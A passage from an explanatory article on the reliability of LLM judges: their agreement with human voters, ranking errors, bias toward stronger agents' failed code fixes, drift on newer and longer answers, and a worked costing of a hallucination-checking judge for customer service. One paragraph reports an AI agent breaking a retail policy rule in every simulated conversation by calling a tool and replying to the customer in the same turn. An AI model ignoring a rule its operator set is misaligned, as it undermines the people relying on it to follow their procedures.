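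Wen and colleagues also had 15 judges choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The judges' scores on IF-RewardBench predicted the quality of those choices better than their scores on earlier instruction-following benchmarks did. This is good evidence for the benchmark, but the researchers measured quality with the same kind of checklist they had used to build IF-RewardBench, which gives it an advantage over benchmarks built differently.

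### Ranking systems

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank systems well if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons. A judge that reverses 30% of verdicts at random will prefer X in

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of them, so X stays ahead. A second judge likes Y's style. It reverses 30% of X's wins but only 10% of Y's. It makes fewer mistakes overall (22%), but prefers X in only

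0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%

of comparisons, and so ranks the systems in the wrong order. More comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Five judges compared the answers in 4,000 Arena votes covering nine chat models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 but a median Kendall correlation above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking. The medians were 0.22 and 0.67, so the second part of the prediction failed.

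| Judge | Agreement with the voter when the judge picked a winner | Kappa | Kendall correlation of rankings | System pairs in the voters' order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

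The agreement column is an estimate from the kappas and tie rates. Kappa looks especially low because the researchers removed human ties, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. Flash-Lite put all but two pairs of systems in the same order as the voters, even though its kappa of 0.30 would normally suggest a poor judge.

GPT-6 Luna did worst, partly because it rated Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than voters did. It also ran with reasoning turned off, and the study can't show how much that mattered. The larger Claude models may have done worse than Haiku because they gave more weight to correctness than voters do.

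Developers without human labels sometimes repeat a comparison using a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong. Haiku and Luna agreed with each other on only eight pairs, and were right about seven of them. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that either is right.

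The study covers only nine systems, and the researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. Its most practical finding is that Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably recover the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs, while Luna failed on 16 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts. Using a small set of human votes to find a suitable judge would have been more useful than collecting thousands of extra verdicts from Luna.

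### When the judge's error rate depends on the agent

A judge's errors can also make one version of an agent look better than another when both are equally good. Suppose both versions succeed on 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of each version's successes, but it accepts 30% of the old version's failures and 50% of the new version's. The old version's measured success rate is 54% + 12% = 66%, and the new version's is 54% + 20% = 74%. The new version appears eight points better only because the judge accepts more of its failures.

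*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that such differences occur in practice. Three judges assessed 35 coding agents' fixes for 250 software issues, without seeing which agent wrote each fix or whether it had passed its tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent. The extremes are noisy for agents with few failures, but all three judges tended to accept failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. This pattern held when Li compared failures on the same issue, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and how readily judges accepted its failures.

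Tests can wrongly fail a good fix, which could produce the same pattern. A separate model reviewed a sample and disputed 23% of the test failures where most judges had accepted the fix. The disputed share was no higher for stronger agents, so wrong test results probably don't explain the pattern, although the reviewer could miss the same errors as the judges.

The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. They were less reliable for deciding whether to release an update. Across 60 comparisons of an old and a new version, they declared a significant improvement eight times when the test results were inconclusive, and missed three real improvements.

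On simulated retail customer-service tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, based on the final state of the shop's database. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The shop's policy barred agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful attempt by Claude. The database check does not cover the rule. The judge was arguably right about the policy, so part of its apparent error came from measuring something different from the database check.

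On the coding tasks, correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because those rates did not apply to the new version. Labelling outputs from both versions works better. With 80 labelled issues, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 with the judge's verdicts added, so the judge saved very little labelling.

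### Judging newer answers

An unchanged judge can become less accurate as the models it assesses improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, judges trained on older models' maths answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer models' answers, and retraining on newer answers raised scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For two of the three models, continuing to train an old judge on newer answers worked almost as well as starting again.

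New questions caused larger drops. Even when the answers came from the same group of models, 17 of 18 trained judges scored 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on questions that were not in their training data. A benchmark that shares questions with a judge's training data will therefore overstate how well the judge does on new questions, even if all the answers are new.

General-purpose judges face part of this problem too. Wen and colleagues found that responses from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because the responses were better and more alike. Before relying on a benchmark, a developer should check which models wrote its answers. If those models are much weaker than the one being judged, the benchmark score probably overstates how accurate the judge will be.

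### Judging longer answers

A judge's accuracy on short answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, with and without rubrics and reference texts, on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The average accuracy was 56.4%. Qwen3-Max with a reference text had the highest average, 67.4%, but that figure excludes creative writing.

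Some of the low scores may reflect ties more than wrong choices. When judges scored or ranked documents, the researchers converted the results into pairwise comparisons and counted a tie as wrong unless the experts had also tied. GPT-5.2 scored only 20% on the content of scientific surveys with a rubric, so far below guessing that the model probably gave many documents equal scores. The researchers also counted documents that exceeded a judge's input limit as wrong.

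Length had no consistent effect. Among documents of the same type, accuracy fell with length for surveys, reasoning chains and one set of research reports, but not for creative writing, and the other sets showed no clear trend. A benchmark should therefore use documents similar in type as well as length to those the judge will evaluate. References raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% on reasoning chains, where the judge could compare final answers, but helped little on one set of research reports.

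Benchmarks with short responses can miss a judge's errors on long ones. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. A response of about 12,000 tokens covered the software at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 100,000 labelled instances covering long medical, legal and academic material. They test whether a judge can find specific faults in the reasoning, such as a claim that the source doesn't support.

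### A judge for hallucinations in customer service

Suppose a company wants an LLM judge to check its customer-service assistant's replies before customers see them, and a person will review every reply the judge flags. The costs and error rates below are illustrative, but the same steps apply with real ones.

**Verdict format.** There is only one reply to assess, so the judge should classify it as supported, unsupported, or no factual claim (for replies such as "Happy to help!"). The judge needs the conversation so far and the policy pages and account records that the assistant used. It should also return a probability, so that the company can adjust how readily it flags replies. Broken procedures, like the one that distorted the comparison of Claude and GPT-4o, should have a separate label.

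Public benchmarks are useful for cutting a long list of judges to about three. The most relevant are the dialogue and search-answer parts of LLM-AggreFact, BEGIN for replies without a factual claim, and the dialogue part of HaluEval with evidence supplied. CompliBench is relevant if the judge will also check procedures. High scores on MT-Bench or JudgeBench are much less relevant, because the judge won't be predicting people's preferences or solving problems. A cheap decision model belongs on the initial list of judges, since Jev came within about a point of GPT-6 at checking answers against evidence.

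**Error costs.** Suppose 5% of replies contain a hallucination and each review costs $2. For simplicity, assume that reviewers always recognise a hallucination. These are the results for two judges on 1,000 replies:

| | Judge A | Judge B | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught, out of 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
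| Cost of reviews | $270 | $98 | $0 |
| Total cost if each missed hallucination costs $25 | $520 | $598 | $1,250 |
| Total cost if each missed hallucination costs $10 | $370 | $298 | $500 |

Judge B is more accurate, but judge A is cheaper if a missed hallucination costs more than about $17. The company should estimate that cost before choosing. Either judge is better than none if the share of its flags that are correct exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, which is 8% when a miss costs $25.

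**Local sample.** Suppose the company settles on $25 and requires the judge to catch at least 80% of hallucinations while flagging no more than 10% of correct replies. It first labels 500 random replies, each from a different conversation, which should include about 25 hallucinations. It uses these replies to set each judge's cut-off and discard the weakest judges. It then tests the best remaining judge on a fresh sample, because the cut-off was chosen to suit the first sample. Another 2,000 replies should include about 100 hallucinations. If the judge catches 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 80% plus or minus about eight points.

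At four minutes each, two people would each need about 170 hours to label all 2,500 replies. Labelling only the flagged replies would take much less time, but it would not reveal the hallucinations that the judge missed.

The company should drop the judge if it catches 16 or fewer of the first 25 hallucinations, because a judge with a true catch rate of 80% would do that badly less than 5% of the time. To pass the larger test, the judge should catch at least 87 of 100, which a judge with that rate would also do less than 5% of the time. A result between 80 and 86 is inconclusive, and the company would have to label more replies or accept more risk.

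The company should also set a separate minimum catch rate for the most expensive mistakes. Mohammadi's judge, for example, missed most invented promises but caught nearly all the other faults. Such promises may be too rare for a random sample to include many, so the company can add one to each of 50 real replies. If the judge catches fewer than 40, the company should reject it whatever its overall result. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones.

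The results apply only to the current assistant. If the company replaces the underlying model, it should label another 500 replies before relying on the judge again, because Li found that the same judge can accept one agent's failures far more often than another's.
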